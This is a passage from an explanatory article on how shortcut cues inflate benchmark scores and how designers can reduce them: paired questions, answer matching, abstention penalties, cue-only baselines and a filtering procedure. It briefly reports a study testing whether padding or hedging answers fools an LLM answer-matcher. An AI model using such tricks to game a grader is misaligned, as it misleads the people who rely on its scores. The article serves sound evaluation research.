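|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| The same, nouns deleted | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| WinoGrande | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| The same, nouns deleted | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| Chance | 50% | 25% |

The drop from single questions to pairs does not by itself measure cues, because getting two answers right is harder for any imperfect model. If a model knew the answers to 43% of the WinoGrande pairs and guessed on the rest, it would score 71.5% on single questions and about 57% on pairs, which is close to RoBERTa's result. On the original challenge, however, the percentages imply that RoBERTa made 28 mistakes, each in a different pair. It had therefore picked the same noun twice in every pair it failed, whereas a guesser would do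 that in about two thirds of its failed pairs. RoBERTa seems to have ignored the crucial word in those sentences and still received half credit for them in the single-question score.

Paired questions can still contain cues that involve the changed word. One original question asks whether Sam's ankles or crutches should be "unnecessary" in a month. The word suits crutches regardless of the rest of the sentence, and RoBERTa solved both twins with the nouns deleted. Elazar and colleagues accept that their scoring reduces the credit for cues but does not remove them.

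Of the 1,267 questions in WinoGrande's validation set, 699 have no twin in the set, and the published scores imply that RoBERTa answered about 84% of these correctly, 12 points more than for the paired questions. A filter should therefore keep or delete twins together.

Paired designs are now common in video benchmarks. Minimal Video Pairs has 55,000 questions, each asked about two nearly identical videos with different answers. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports that the best models of the time scored 40.2% on it, while people scored 92.9% and chance was 25%.

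### Taking the options away

Many of the cues in multiple-choice benchmarks are in the options, which is why models can do well on some of these benchmarks without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues recommend replacing multiple choice with answer matching. The model sees only the question and writes its own answer, and a second model judges whether that answer means the same as the official one.

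The first test used MATH, a set of mathematics problems for which a program can reliably check written answers. Scott's π measured agreement with the program, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A small matching model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. Multiple-choice results for the same problems reached only 0.26, mostly because the tested model often picked the right option for problems it could not solve without options. A much larger model that graded the answers without seeing the official ones reached 0.72. On two science and general knowledge benchmarks, recent matching models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

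Scores and rankings both changed. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20% across models, and the best model tested scored 60%. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that scores on image questions also mostly fell, and that the new rankings did not reliably match the multiple-choice ones. The matching model could be a new weakness, but Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, found that padding an answer or hedging between several answers generally did not raise scores. However, one small matching model was far too lenient.

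Answer matching removes every cue that depends on comparing options, including those nobody has identified, but it leaves cues in the questions. The numerical questions in VSI-Bench have no options, yet they showed the largest gain in the stress test.

Removing the answer options also suits only some tasks. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions they converted, because many made sense only with their options or had several good answers. The remaining questions skewed towards science and engineering. HellaSwag would be hard to convert because a story can continue in many sensible ways, and an NLI item needs its three labels.

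### Letting a model decline to answer

Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that a model that must always choose a label loses nothing by following a weak cue. Their example is a reviewer who writes that, to their great surprise, a film turned out different from what they had thought. The reviewer could be pleased or disappointed. A RoBERTa model trained on film reviews labelled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods of tracing its decision all placed "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words.

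A designer can let models abstain and subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering is worthwhile only when

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

With *c* = 1 the threshold is 50%, so a model can't raise its expected score by answering from a cue that makes it right only 40% of the time. It can still gain from a strong cue, and the penalty would not have stopped the RoBERTa model from answering, because that model gave its answer a probability close to 100%.

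Designers can also include questions that have no answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) combines many such datasets and found that models' ability to abstain ranged from nearly perfect on questions nobody can answer to almost none on another dataset. Post-training generally improved abstention, but not when the question left out necessary context. The datasets also contain answerable questions, so a model can't do well by always declining. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used a sample of 8,220 prompts from the benchmark, of which 44.7% were unanswerable. Including both kinds of question creates a new label, answerable or not, which the wording of a question may reveal, so the designer should run a partial-input test on that label too.

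Schwartz and Stanovsky also recommend adding contexts in which a default fails, such as negation, sarcasm and metaphor. In a test set, these items help identify models that rely on the default, but only for the kinds of context the designer thought to include.

### Keeping cues in the training data

Reif and Schwartz did the reverse of filtering, training models on items that follow a dataset's usual patterns and testing them on the exceptions. They selected as exceptions items that a model was slow to learn, items that a partial-input model got wrong, or items whose label was unusual among similar items. Across four datasets, removing the exceptions from the training data lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on the test exceptions by an average of 8, 16 and 33 points respectively. On the full MultiNLI test data, its accuracy fell only from 90.4% to 88.4%, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed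 the problem. On the HANS items where word overlap is misleading, the same kind of training reduced accuracy from 56.5% to 2.9%.

The method turns an old dataset into a hard test with little effort and shows when models rely on cues. But it covers only the cues that the selection method can find, and items that a model is slow to learn include many with wrong official answers. The exceptions made up 13% to 21% of the original test data, so a small test set would leave too few of them. The method also tests training methods more than finished models. Reif and Schwartz did not try it on models that see only a few examples in a prompt.

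### Private, new and generated items

Keeping the test items private, or replacing them regularly, prevents models from memorising the answers, but it does not remove cues if the new items come from the same process. Gardner and colleagues likewise expect additional data to contain similar biases. In the VSI-Bench experiment, training on 10,000 questions from different rooms still raised the blind score by 18.8 points. A model trained on those questions would have much the same advantage on a secret test set made from the same templates.

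Having a language model write the items makes them easier to replace but can add new cues. Chandak and colleagues tested a version of MMLU in which a language model had written all the questions and options. A classifier that saw only the options scored 61%, compared with 39% on the original. Each new set of items therefore needs its own audit. A designer can also change the process between editions, for instance by using different writers, instructions or templates, since a cue learned from one edition may then fail on the next.

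### Reporting what a cue-only model can do

Whatever remedy a designer chooses, a cue-only model, which sees only part of each item, will probably still score above chance. Publishing that score helps readers interpret the main one. Suppose a model gets 78% of a benchmark's items right with the full input, and a cue-only model gets 48% right. Both models can be right on at most 48% of the items, so the full-input model alone is right on at least 78 − 48 = 30% of them.

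The true figure could be as high as 52%, the share of items the cue-only model gets wrong. Publishing the answers to individual items would show the exact figure. For example, the results might look like this.

| | Cue-only model right | Cue-only model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-input model right | 44% | 34% | 78% |
| Full-input model wrong | 4% | 18% | 22% |
| Total | 48% | 52% | 100% |

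Here, 34% of all items are ones that the full model gets right and the cue-only model misses. The full model did not necessarily understand those items. Some of its answers may be lucky guesses, and others may depend on cues that are visible only when the whole item is present, or that a stronger cue-only model would have found. The 44% does not measure how often the full model relied on cues, since it may have solved many of those items properly. The percentages also vary by chance. With 1,000 items, the 30-point difference between the two scores is uncertain by about three points either way.

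Published comparisons sometimes conclude more than their scores support. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested models on questions with sound and images. The models scored 9 to 23 points above chance with only the text, and roughly 45 to 55 points above chance with everything. The paper concludes that shortcuts in the text account for a minority of the full performance. The text alone cannot produce the full scores, but the comparison does not measure how much the models relied on the text when they also had the sound and images.

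Repeating the cue-only test helps separate lucky guesses from knowledge. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, GPT-6 Astra attempted all 522 tasks three times without the images or videos. It solved 67 tasks at least once, but only 4 on all three attempts. Most of its successes therefore look like guesses, often on questions with two possible answers. This is strong evidence of what a leading model can do without preparation, but only a test that includes training on the benchmark's own questions could show whether a model might learn more.

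### When to stop filtering

A designer who filters needs to decide in advance when to stop, because scores will keep falling whether or not further filtering improves the benchmark. The following procedure combines precautions from the experiments above, but its specific numbers are judgement calls.

1. **Choose several unlike adversaries.** They should differ in how they work and in what they see. For a reading benchmark, one could be a word-counting program that sees only the options, another a language model trained on the questions without their passages, and another a leading model prompted with the same partial input. In video benchmarks, designers can also show a single frame or put the frames in the wrong order, as *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes.
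2. **Hold one adversary back.** It should come from a different model family and play no part in the filtering.
3. **Set a removal budget.** For example, the designer might allow the deletion of 30% of all items and at most half of any question type, so that no skill disappears from the test.
4. **Compare every round with random removal.** After each round, the designer retrains the adversaries on the remaining items, with twins and questions about the same passage in the same part of the data. The comparison is a set of perhaps 20 random deletions, each removing the same number of items from each question type.
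5. **Have people recheck the survivors.** After each round, qualified people answer a sample of the remaining items without seeing the official answers, and the designer corrects or removes faulty items.

Filtering stops when the budget runs out, or when a round lowers the cue-only scores no more than removing items at random does. It also stops if the recheck shows a rising share of disputed answers. In that case the designer should return to the version before the last round, since wrong answers tend to accumulate among the items that models fail.

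The designer then runs the final test once, using the held-back adversary, because filtering has shaped the dataset around the mistakes of the other adversaries. Both the Ukrainian judges' exam and GoldenSwag looked cleaner than they were until a different model was given only the answer options. If the designer filters again in response to the final test, the held-back adversary becomes part of the filter, and the next audit needs a new one.

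Suppose the benchmark has four options per question, the adversaries used for filtering end at 28% accuracy, and a held-back adversary that sees only the cues scores 41%. The designer should publish the 41% next to the benchmark's main results, along with the held-back adversary's inputs, training data and answer to every item. Anyone who tests a new model can then count the questions that the model answered correctly and the held-back adversary missed.
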